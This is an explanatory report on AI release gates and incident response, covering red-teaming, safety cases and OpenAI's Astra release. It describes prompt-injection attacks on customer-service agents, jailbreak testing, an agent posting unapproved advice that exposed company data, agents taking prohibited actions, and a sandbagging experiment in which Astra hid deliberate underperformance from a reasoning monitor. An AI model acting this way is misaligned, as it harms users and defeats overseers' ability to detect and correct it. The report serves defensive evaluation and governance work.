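# Pre-deployment security gates and incident escalation for AI releases

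## What release gates and incident escalation are

A release gate is a required checkpoint at which a named person or body reviews evidence about a system and decides whether it may move to its next stage of use. For an AI system, that stage may be internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model, or external deployment, in which customers or the public do. Incident escalation means passing a sign that something has gone wrong, or seems to have, to people with more authority or different expertise until it reaches someone who can stop the system. Software companies used both processes long before they released AI models. The two depend on each other because reviewers at a gate want to know who will respond if the release goes badly, and an incident can send a released system back for another review.

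### One system, from test to fix

A hypothetical phone company builds an AI agent to handle customer service. The agent is a language model connected to the company's account system. It can look up a bill, change a contact address, send a password-reset link and credit a customer up to $50 without asking a human.

Before launch, the company spends two weeks on adversarial testing, or red teaming, in which people and software try to make the system fail, leak or help an attacker. One tester plays a customer who has lost both phone and email. Another hides instructions to the agent inside a complaint letter. In 300 attempts to take over someone else's account, the agent sends a reset link to the wrong person 12 times. The engineers then add two safeguards, or measures that lower risk. One is a check outside the model that blocks reset links to any address less than a week old. The other is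 a classifier, a second, smaller model that reads each conversation for signs of fraud. The testers repeat their 300 attempts and none succeeds.

An agent can pass every test and still be unsafe. If it failed once in every hundred attempts on average, 300 independent attempts would still show no failures about one time in twenty, and the testers tried only the tricks they could think of. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is called the residual risk, and the release gate is the point where someone decides whether the company can accept it. In this case the head of security decides, rather than the manager whose bonus depends on the launch date. She has the test record, the list of safeguards and a page on what could still go wrong. At a developer of the most powerful models, she might also have capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stricter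 safeguards, and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. She approves the agent for one customer in twenty, provided that someone with the power to switch it off is on call at all hours.

Five weeks later, at ten past two on a Sunday morning, a monitor shows the agent handing out credits at four times its usual rate. This is an AI security event, meaning an observed sign that an AI system has been attacked or misused, or has acted without authorization. It may be harmless, since a billing error the day before would cause the same increase. The analyst on duty reads twenty of the conversations and finds the same pasted paragraph in most of them, worded so that the agent treats the credit as already approved. The event is now an incident, which means someone has judged that it needs a coordinated response. The analyst gives it a severity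 level, which determines how fast the company must act and whom it must tell. The analyst has no authority to switch anything off, and so escalates the incident by calling the duty manager, who has that authority.

By 2:31 the manager has disabled the agent's ability to issue credits and left its other functions running. This is containment, which means stopping harm from continuing or spreading before anyone fully knows the cause. On Sunday afternoon the engineers trace the problem to Thursday's update, which the team had thought too small for a full review. They do a rollback, withdrawing Thursday's version and restoring the one before it. On Monday the team adds a filter to block the pasted paragraph. The lasting repair is to retrain the model, which takes two weeks. The retrained agent then goes back to the head of security, who must approve it before it can issue credits again, and the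 test now includes the paragraph and a few hundred variants of it.

Something similar happened in 2026 at Meta, whose Instagram service had an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, described a video in which an attacker asked the assistant to link a target's account to a new email address, then received a code there that allowed a password reset. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the tool worked as intended, but a bug in separate code let reset links go to addresses that did not match the account. The two versions are compatible. If Meta's is right, finding the flaw would have required testing the whole tool, including its connection to real accounts, rather than the model alone.

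Meta disabled the tool on 31 May, the day it discovered the attacks, and promised to fix the address check before any relaunch. But Meta had been slow to detect them. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 17 April, 44 days earlier, as the start of the breach and 20,225 as the number of people affected. By the time Meta acted, instructions for the attack were spreading on the messaging service Telegram.

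### Where the two processes come from

A well-documented ancestor of the AI release gate is the Final Security Review, which Microsoft introduced in late 2002 and early 2003, before Windows Server 2003. According to *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005), the review had to answer the question, "From a security viewpoint, is this software ready to deliver to customers?" A central security team, independent of the group that had written the software, answered it. The review was meant to show top management how well the software would withstand attack. Lipner and Howard, who worked on security at Microsoft, considered it infeasible to find every remaining flaw. If testers broke in easily at this late stage, the right response was to redo the earlier work, not just patch the holes they had found. Early results looked good, with the web server in Windows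 Server 2003 needing one security bulletin in its first two years, but Lipner and Howard thought it premature to credit the process.

Microsoft's *Phase 5*, a later set of rules for the release stage, allows three outcomes. The software can pass, pass with exceptions that the team logs and corrects in the next release, or be refused approval by the security advisor. After a refusal, the team must either meet the requirements or take the dispute to senior executives, with a written account of the risk and the reasons for accepting it. Before release, the team must also name the engineers and managers who will respond to incidents, and someone must be reachable 24 hours a day. Microsoft now releases an approved build to the development team first and then to larger and larger groups, which it calls rings, much as the phone company starts with one customer in twenty.

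Organized incident response dates from the Morris worm, a program that spread itself across the early internet in November 1988. According to Communications of the ACM, a memo to the head of DARPA, the US defence research agency, recommended a national team on duty around the clock, and the Computer Emergency Response Team was formed at Carnegie Mellon University on 14 November. Response teams later adopted a cycle of preparation, detection, containment and recovery, and review, using the lessons of each review in the next round of preparation.

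That cycle suited a time when incidents were rare and most were over in a day or two. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes it part of continuous security risk management. Its rationale is that incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. The guide defines the distinction that the phone company's analyst had to make. An event is any observable occurrence involving computers, even a single login attempt. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence. An incident actually or imminently endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or breaks the law or a security policy. Telling whether an adverse event is an incident often takes further analysis.

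### What AI changes

Both processes developed around software that mostly does the same thing given the same input, so programmers could confirm that they had fixed a bug by repeating the test that found it. But Microsoft points out in its guidance on AI incidents that a prompt that makes an AI model produce harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow.

Tests that repeat the same job show how much this matters for agents. *CoworkerBench* (2026) scored three runs of its best agent, Astra 6.2 max, on each of 94 everyday office tasks. The agent completed 84.0% of the tasks at least once but only 50.0% in all three runs. It had mixed results on 32 tasks, and on 16 of those, at least one failed run included an action the task prohibited. On one task, the agent succeeded in some runs but in others made an advertiser an offer that nobody had approved.

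More attempts widen the gap between completing a task once and completing it every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but only 17.60% all 20 times. Claude Opus 5, the most dependable model, completed 47.53% all 20 times. These figures measure task completion, not how often an agent would give away an account under attack, but they show that a single clean run is weak evidence at a gate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for repeated runs, with more of them where mistakes cost more, and for minimum results that reviewers set before testing starts. Setting them in advance prevents anyone from choosing the pass mark after seeing the scores.

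Investigators face the same variability after an incident, and there may be no faulty line of code to find. Microsoft's guidance says that training data, fine-tuning, the user's context and retrieved documents can combine to cause bad behaviour, and it warns teams against stalling until they have isolated a single defect. Agents can also take different paths on different runs of the same task, which complicates auditing, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Replaying a prompt may not reproduce the harmful output, so the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) tells operators to keep the raw outputs, along with the prompts and settings that produced them.

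Repairs also take longer and come in stages. Microsoft's responders aim to reduce active harm within the first hour by blocking known bad inputs, applying filters or restricting access. They spend the next 24 hours looking for related cases and extending those measures. They change the classifiers or the model itself only after that. This may require retraining, and the Coalition for Secure AI wants checks on performance, safety and compliance before the model returns to service. One passed test is weak evidence and cannot confirm that a repair has held, so Microsoft keeps a watch period after each stage.

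Nelson and colleagues define an incident broadly enough to include harm without an attacker, although all seven of their examples involve one. AI agents make that breadth necessary. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, citing reporting by The Information, describes a case at Meta in early 2026. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague had an AI agent analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. Someone acted on the advice, and for over two hours engineers could see large amounts of company data that they were not authorized to see. No outsider had broken in, but Meta graded the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. The Coalition for Secure AI has a category for unexpected actions of this kind, "rogue agentic AI", though its own, milder example is a system that closes a curtain because the user said thanks.

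### Deciding to start and deciding to stop

Reviewers at a release gate decide whether the evidence justifies putting a system into use. They usually have days or weeks, and Microsoft's *Phase 5* allows from a few days to six weeks for the final review. During an incident, responders decide whether the evidence justifies stopping a system that is already running, often within minutes and with most of the facts missing. They have so little time because the system works quickly. In Microsoft's example, a gap in a safety classifier can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first.

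Doubt therefore affects the two decisions differently. At the gate, a cautious rule delays the release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces OpenAI's rule that it does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Under that rule, a reviewer who is unsure holds the model back, although someone still has to decide how much is sufficient. In December 2025, METR compared twelve company policies and found that nine included conditions for halting a deployment.

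Microsoft advises escalating early, because an unnecessary escalation does little harm and a late one can do a great deal. This reasoning is sound for the analyst's phone call but applies less easily to shutting the agent down, which does harm if customers have no other way to get back into their accounts. Acting too quickly can also destroy evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment, while Microsoft recommends putting containment first and investigating at the same time.

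Published guidance also differs on who decides to shut a system down. Nelson and colleagues suggest that an organization's leadership may hold the authority to shut down critical services. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample chart, the incident commander, who runs the response, is accountable for taking a model offline, and the engineers carry it out. An incident commander can act in minutes, while a leadership team may take longer because it has to arrange a meeting.

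Before the alert comes, a company has to decide whether to delay the launch if the head of security cannot tell whether the agent is safe enough, and whether to turn the agent off if the duty manager cannot tell at 2:10 whether the credits are fraudulent. It also has to decide whether an executive who answers for the launch date may overrule either of them or order the restart.

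## How a release gate works, from trigger to decision

A release gate has a trigger, evidence, a standard for judging it, and a short list of possible decisions. OpenAI has published rules for each. In August and September 2026, it applied them to Astra, a model that proved unusually good at breaking into computers.

### What triggers a review

A new model is the obvious trigger for a review. Researchers run the model, and then the developer's staff use it, well before the public does, so a single review just before launch would cover neither period. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news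 report on the document.

During research, OpenAI keeps the model in environments cut off from the internet. When staff start using it for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk because the model's actions now directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. 日本時事新聞 reports that before allowing this access, OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. OpenAI also replays past jobs from Codex, its coding agent, to see how the new model tends to behave, and checks how easy the model is to monitor. A model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down its intention to cheat while it reasons.

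Public release brings far more users, some of whom want the model to do harm. OpenAI therefore runs more evaluations, attacks its most advanced models with automated tools and publishes a system card. For the most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. Reviewers also recheck the alerts from the period of staff use for changes in the model's behaviour. Internal deployment provides useful evidence for the public release decision, but it is risky because staff have to give the model real access to find out what it does with it.

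A model can also need a new review while staying at the same stage. This can happen when a team rewords the standing instructions in the model's prompt, connects it to another tool, replaces a classifier, or fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a narrower set of examples).

### Why approval covers one exact version

A reviewer approves a particular combination of model weights, prompt, tools, permissions, surrounding classifiers and permitted users. If any of these changes, the test results may no longer apply. The hypothetical phone company's trouble began with an update that the team had thought too small for a full review.

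Astra, for example, has more than one configuration. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that the charted results came from Daybreak Blue, a form of access intended for cyber defenders, not from the default version. The same weights can do more in one configuration than in the other, so approving the default version would not cover Daybreak Blue.

In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) measured how one sentence in a prompt can change what AI agents do. Three agents each chose how much of their resources to put into a shared fund. If the fund fell short of its target, a rule eliminated one of them, which represented shutting down or throttling an agent in a real system. Chen kept the agents, task and payoffs the same and changed only the wording. In one-round games between agents running on GPT-5.1, the rule always eliminated the poorest agent if the fund fell short. The poorest agent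 was eliminated in 81% of these games when the prompt stated this, but in only 22% when the prompt didn't say who would be eliminated, because the agents then put much more into the fund.

Changing the model could reverse the results. A rule that eliminated the richest agent was the safest of five for Gemini 3 Pro and the least safe for four of the other six models Chen tested. These were simple games in which the agents could not talk to each other, so the percentages should not be applied to a customer service agent. But the results are good evidence that a one-sentence edit can invalidate an earlier test result.

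Chen proposes that companies treat approval as a loop. A company would test its planned rule on its own agents and in its own setting, and approve the rule only if failure rates stay below limits stated for the purpose. It would then monitor the system and test again after any change to the resources, model, prompt or rule. Monitoring is necessary because an approval can stop being valid even if nobody changes anything. In three-round games, the GPT-5.1 agents worked out the unnamed rule by watching who was eliminated, and the failure rate rose from 22% to 65%.

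Few companies could follow every step of this loop for every change. A team that edits its prompt every day cannot bring in outside experts every day, so the kind of change has to determine the kind of test. After a prompt edit, the team can rerun its automated tests, including every attack that has worked before. A new tool requires new attacks because none of the old ones used it. After adding a new classifier, the company needs new evidence of how well its safeguards work, but can still rely on its evidence about what the model can do. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so both kinds of evidence may no longer hold.

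OpenAI also uses both quick tests and deeper ones. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the most severe risks, OpenAI wrote that it was releasing models more often and needed evaluations that could keep up, with occasional deeper checks to confirm that the quick ones still worked. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, describes the quick evaluations. They measure proxies for dangerous ability, and OpenAI decides in advance what performance would suggest that a model may have reached a new threshold. It can then add slower evidence, such as attacks by human experts and expensive outside evaluations.

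The weak point of this arrangement is that if the quick proxy test misses a new ability, nobody orders the slow test. Better tools and prompting methods can also get more out of a model over time, even if its weights have not changed. OpenAI therefore treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound. It also keeps a model report, a written account of a model's risks and safeguards. According to BlockPort's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reassesses the report at least every six months and revises it when further training changes the model's capabilities or a new integration raises the risk.

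### Capability thresholds and what they require

OpenAI's standard starts from what a model can do. The Preparedness Framework tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the Critical threshold creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

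OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for cyber offence. The upper two closely follow the wording of High and Critical. Tier 3 refers to zero-day exploits, working attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Cyber tier | What the model can do | Closest level in the Preparedness Framework | What that level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Gives help equivalent to public sources, or material technical help with attacks that use known methods | Below High | No cyber-specific safeguards |
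| Tier 2 | Lets small organizations scale up attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | High | Security controls, safeguards against misuse for public release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour for large-scale staff use |
| Tier 3 | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Critical | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |

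The Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold for harm than the other document. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the other document's threshold is thousands of deaths. A cyberattack that caused $5 billion in damage would far exceed the Framework's threshold but fall well short of the other document's.

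Reviewers often cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. "Many" critical systems could mean five or five hundred, and a model that fails to break into a system may succeed later with better tools. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company was already planning as though new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025). OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

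This practice puts the burden of proof in the right place. If OpenAI wrongly treats a harmless model as dangerous, it loses time and annoys legitimate users, whereas the opposite mistake could give an attack tool to anyone with an account. But as models improve, reviewers will be able to rule out less and less, so most new models will count as having crossed the threshold, making it less useful for telling them apart. The release decision will then depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards are good enough.

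### Judging the risk that remains

OpenAI judges residual risk by considering how likely harm is and how large it would be, assessing whether the safeguards are proportionate, and adding a safety margin.

If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI writes down why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. If the phone company's head of security had written that her approval assumed no change to the model since testing, Thursday's update would have cancelled the approval, however small the update looked to the engineers.

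### Safety cases

A safety case sets out the whole argument for a system so that others can challenge it. The definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) requires the argument to be defensible. Chen's template for a safety case has five parts: the hazard, the claims, the evidence, the defeaters (facts that would invalidate the argument) and the monitoring that must continue after approval.

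For the phone company, the hazard is that the agent lets a stranger into a customer's account. The claim is that reset links go only to addresses the customer controls. The company's evidence is 300 failed attacks and a check that blocks links to any address added less than a week ago. Someone looking for defeaters might notice that the agent can also change a contact address, so an attacker could add a new one, wait eight days and ask for the link. The 300 attacks would not have shown this if every tester had finished within a day. The company would then need a stronger check, or at least an alert for resets sent to recently added addresses.

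Safety cases usually cover systems that are about to be deployed. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea to training, calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding good results, so a model with tools can do damage while it is still learning. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

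*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes what OpenAI's training safety guidelines require. The documentation must cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A member of another team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must reply. Senior reviewers, each with a veto, then read the case. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, later undermines the case, OpenAI must immediately start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

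The dissent report is a sensible addition because the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. A dissenter at the same company may want that too, although it is easier to criticize a colleague's argument when criticism is the assignment. A harder problem is that the model changes throughout training, so nobody can test the finished version before the run begins, and the safety case has to rely on containment and monitoring. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI likewise does not yet rely on a model's good behaviour alone to prevent harm during the research stage.

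OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into effect when it published them, and it expected to revise them.

### The possible decisions

Reviewers can approve a release, approve it with limited access, require more safeguards or hold the system back. Limited access is a middle option, like Microsoft's pass with exceptions, but it restricts who can use the system instead of listing what to correct later. The developer gives the riskiest abilities only to people it has vetted, or starts with a small group. Each time the developer wants to widen access, it needs a separate decision.

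A requirement for more safeguards can look the same from outside as a hold, since the product is not released in either case. The difference is that a team told to add safeguards knows what it has to do. A request for more evidence falls somewhere between the two. Not For Private Gain's *sept 2026 update* (2026), from a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had asked for information or more data before its final review on many other occasions.

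Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of models whose capabilities outran its ability to control them, but weakened this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument against a long, one-sided halt to training, but a much weaker one against holding one product for a few weeks while engineers finish the safeguards. Every developer could also make the same argument, and if all of them relied on it, none would ever stop.

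### How OpenAI decided on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical cyber capability. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from internal evaluations and expert assessments. It had rated its earlier models no higher than High. OpenAI tightened its security controls, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them, and began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It also planned for government agencies and outside safety organizations to test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release.

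This decision combined a demand for more safeguards with a partial hold. It is less clear whether it followed OpenAI's own rules. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework calls for halting further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified a standard of protection for that level. OpenAI did not halt all development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new requirements and continued, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused.

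OpenAI has two possible defences. The first is that the rule may not have strictly applied yet, because on 7 August OpenAI had only failed to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's practice of treating such a model as if it had crossed. The second is that the new controls were the missing standard, so work that met them could continue. This is more persuasive, but it means that OpenAI wrote the standard when a product that depended on it was nearly finished. Outsiders cannot check the result closely, because the August posts describe the controls only in general terms and do not set out what a Critical standard requires.

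On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold. Among other evidence, Astra had turned previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser into a working attack. In the same post, OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm and that it could release the model.

OpenAI considered both that attackers could use Astra to cause such harm and that the model could cause it by taking actions nobody had authorized. To guard against attackers, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added classifiers and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered high-risk. It used training and monitors to prevent unauthorized actions. The monitors check the model's reasoning and can stop a task.

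OpenAI also let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first, with Daybreak Blue to follow. For everyone else, the company expected the safeguards to obstruct legitimate work more than it ultimately intended. By 11 September, Astra was on the market. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand was straining OpenAI's computers and that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

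The decision that the safeguards were good enough came 25 days after "cannot rule out". Astra could still be released after crossing the highest threshold, because the threshold only determined how strong the safeguards had to be. The release depended on OpenAI judging them strong enough.

### What counts as "sufficiently minimized"

OpenAI did not say in the September post how much residual risk would have been too much, so two careful reviewers could have read the same evidence and disagreed. For example, they could have disagreed about whether it was enough that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

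A reviewer who favoured release could call this a large improvement and add that the refusals are only one layer, backed by classifiers, account monitoring and limits on access. If the classifiers stopped nine in ten of the requests that get past the model, fewer than 1% would get past both.

A reviewer who opposed release could cite the same 91.5%, which means that about one request in twelve got past the model. An attacker who tried ten separate tricks, each with that chance of working, would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past the refusals. The classifiers might not help much if wording that gets past the model tends to get past them too. A single success could do great harm, since Critical capability includes finding unknown flaws in critical systems.

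Better evidence could settle part of this disagreement. OpenAI could measure how often the same attack defeats every layer at once. The September post doesn't include that figure and leaves further detail to the system card. But the reviewers might still disagree about how much risk to accept in return for a model that also helps defenders find and fix flaws, and no test can settle that. A launch date could also influence this judgment without anyone noticing, including the reviewer.

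Fixing pass marks before testing would leave less room for judgment, though someone still has to choose them. Chen's procedure uses fixed pass marks, and METR found that two developers, xAI and Magic, relied more than most on benchmark scores in their safety policies.

Judgment has advantages, though. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI was concerned that the result was contaminated, meaning the model had seen test material during training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from more recent flaws. A rule tied to the old score would not have accounted for that concern. A model may also recognize a test and behave differently, or deliberately do badly. In that case, the Preparedness Framework tells evaluators to find a way around the deception or assume a conservative upper limit for the model's ability, and both require judgment.

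Pass marks also work poorly for new risks. Aircraft engineers can set an acceptable failure rate for a part because they have decades of data on how similar parts fail. Nobody has a comparable record for models that can find unknown flaws in critical systems on their own, so a precise limit would mostly be a guess. A reviewer might also have to approve a system that scored just under the limit but did something alarming that the test did not count.

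It is probably better to send a system back without discussion if it scores worse than a limit set in advance, and to use judgment in a full review to decide whether to release a system that passes. OpenAI does something similar when it looks for dangerous capabilities. It uses fixed scores to identify models that may have reached a threshold, then makes a broader judgment about whether they have. It has published no equivalent scores for Astra's safeguards. It could, for example, have announced in August that it would not release Astra if any single trick defeated both the refusals and the classifiers in more than a stated share of attempts.

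## What adversarial testing before release can and cannot show

OpenAI's reviewers relied on adversarial tests to judge both how dangerous Astra was and whether its safeguards were good enough. Some tests measured what the model could do, some measured how well its safeguards resisted attack, and others checked whether it stayed within its permissions when nobody was attacking it. A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model can refuse every harmful request from a stranger and still exceed its permissions by deleting a customer's files while helping with a task.

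| Question | What testers do | Who does it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| How dangerous are the model's abilities? | Set it harmful tasks in a closed environment, usually with safeguards off | The developer's automated suites and experts, and outside security firms | The model succeeds at a task that signals dangerous ability |
| How well do the safeguards resist attack? | Try to trick the model, or the whole product, into giving forbidden help | Automated attackers, human red teams, outside firms and government testers | Forbidden help gets through, or the safeguards block legitimate work |
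| Does the model stay within its permissions? | Give it ordinary work with an obstacle or a temptation in the way | The developer and outside research groups | The model does something nobody authorized, even if it finishes the job |

### Measuring dangerous abilities

Automated test suites measure ability with the least human effort, because software sets the tasks and checks the results. ExploitBench, the public test on which Astra scored 100%, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model receives the flawed code, the fix, a short description of the flaw and some debugging tools. It has five attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. Intermediate steps earn partial credit, and one attempt that ends with the model running code of its choice earns full credit. When OpenAI launched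 Astra, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous best model for cyber work, had scored 78.5%.

OpenAI was concerned about contamination because, on one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. The replacement set contains 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reported that Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set and produced much less output. Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its attacks. These discoveries are better evidence of dangerous ability than the perfect score, since Astra could hardly have memorized them.

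A secondary source, noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 39% on the rebuilt test. The drop from 100% is not a reliable measure of how much Astra had memorized, because the two figures may use different scoring. ExploitBench gives full credit if one of five attempts succeeds. If 39% is the average for a single attempt, five independent attempts at a typical flaw would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. A reviewer would need both tests scored the same way to separate the effect of memorization from the effect of scoring.

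Expert assessments cover fewer targets than automated suites, but the targets can be real. OpenAI's security staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The staff watched for safety problems but were not allowed to suggest ideas, because OpenAI wanted to know what the model could do unaided. Astra succeeded after 29 hours. The staff then realized that their copy of the browser lacked some of the released version's protections, which made the result much less convincing. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

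Irregular, an AI security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" group. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, although OpenAI's experts had watched Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular's result does not rule out that ability, because a failed test shows only that the model did not succeed with the targets, tools and time it was given. OpenAI was right to base its Critical rating on the successes, since they prove that Astra has the ability.

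Safety training can make a model look less able than it is. In a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, Astra refused many questions and answered 63% correctly, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The higher figure is the cautious one to use, since someone who got past the refusals might receive the answers. OpenAI also tests for the most dangerous biological abilities using a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual refusals.

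A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it sandbags by choice, but OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch Astra if it did sandbag.

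A low score, even an accurate one, applies only to the model tested. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher risk threshold for biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the model's system card, agreed but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

### Attacking the safeguards

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI generated the jailbreaks with other AI models, including an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Its 95% confidence intervals are 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol, so the gap is too large to be due to chance in the selection of prompts.

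The comparison still somewhat overstates Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol. The attackers were instructed to get past GPT models, and OpenAI acknowledges that it designed the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the test design partly explains GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. Astra had also trained against some of the same attackers. To test whether its resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker not used in training. A separate score for that half would be more useful to a reviewer than the combined 91.5%.

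A fixed set also does not adapt to the model's answers, as a real attacker would. OpenAI therefore ran a second kind of test, in which the attacker reads each answer and adjusts its approach over several turns. Astra passes only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed. Gray Swan, which develops automated red-teaming tools, scored 1,810 prompt injections in a similar way. These are instructions hidden in material the agent reads, like the ones in the phone company's complaint letter. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one attack succeeding was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

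The 91.5% figure is for the model alone. OpenAI also attacked Astra while its classifiers and other safeguards were on. It began with regression tests, which replay old attacks to check that they still fail. Neither the old jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a working attack on ExploitBench. These tests are useful because later training can reopen a hole that engineers had closed, but they can't rule out holes that nobody has found. When OpenAI searched for new techniques, it found some that got Astra to help develop attacks, and it added measures to block them.

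Four private red-teaming organizations also tested the safeguards. They had better access than ordinary users and could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocks and how much it damages the model's ability to do the work. The testers may therefore still have got some forbidden answers.

Skilled attackers with enough time have generally succeeded in getting past models' safeguards. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, reported that every frontier model remained vulnerable, although the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models. Differences in the models' general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance, so a developer cannot assume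 that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak. Finding a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise found that the strongest safeguards required longer and more sophisticated attacks, but only for certain kinds of request. A release reviewer should therefore ask how many hours of expert work a safeguard withstood, and on which subject, rather than whether it passed.

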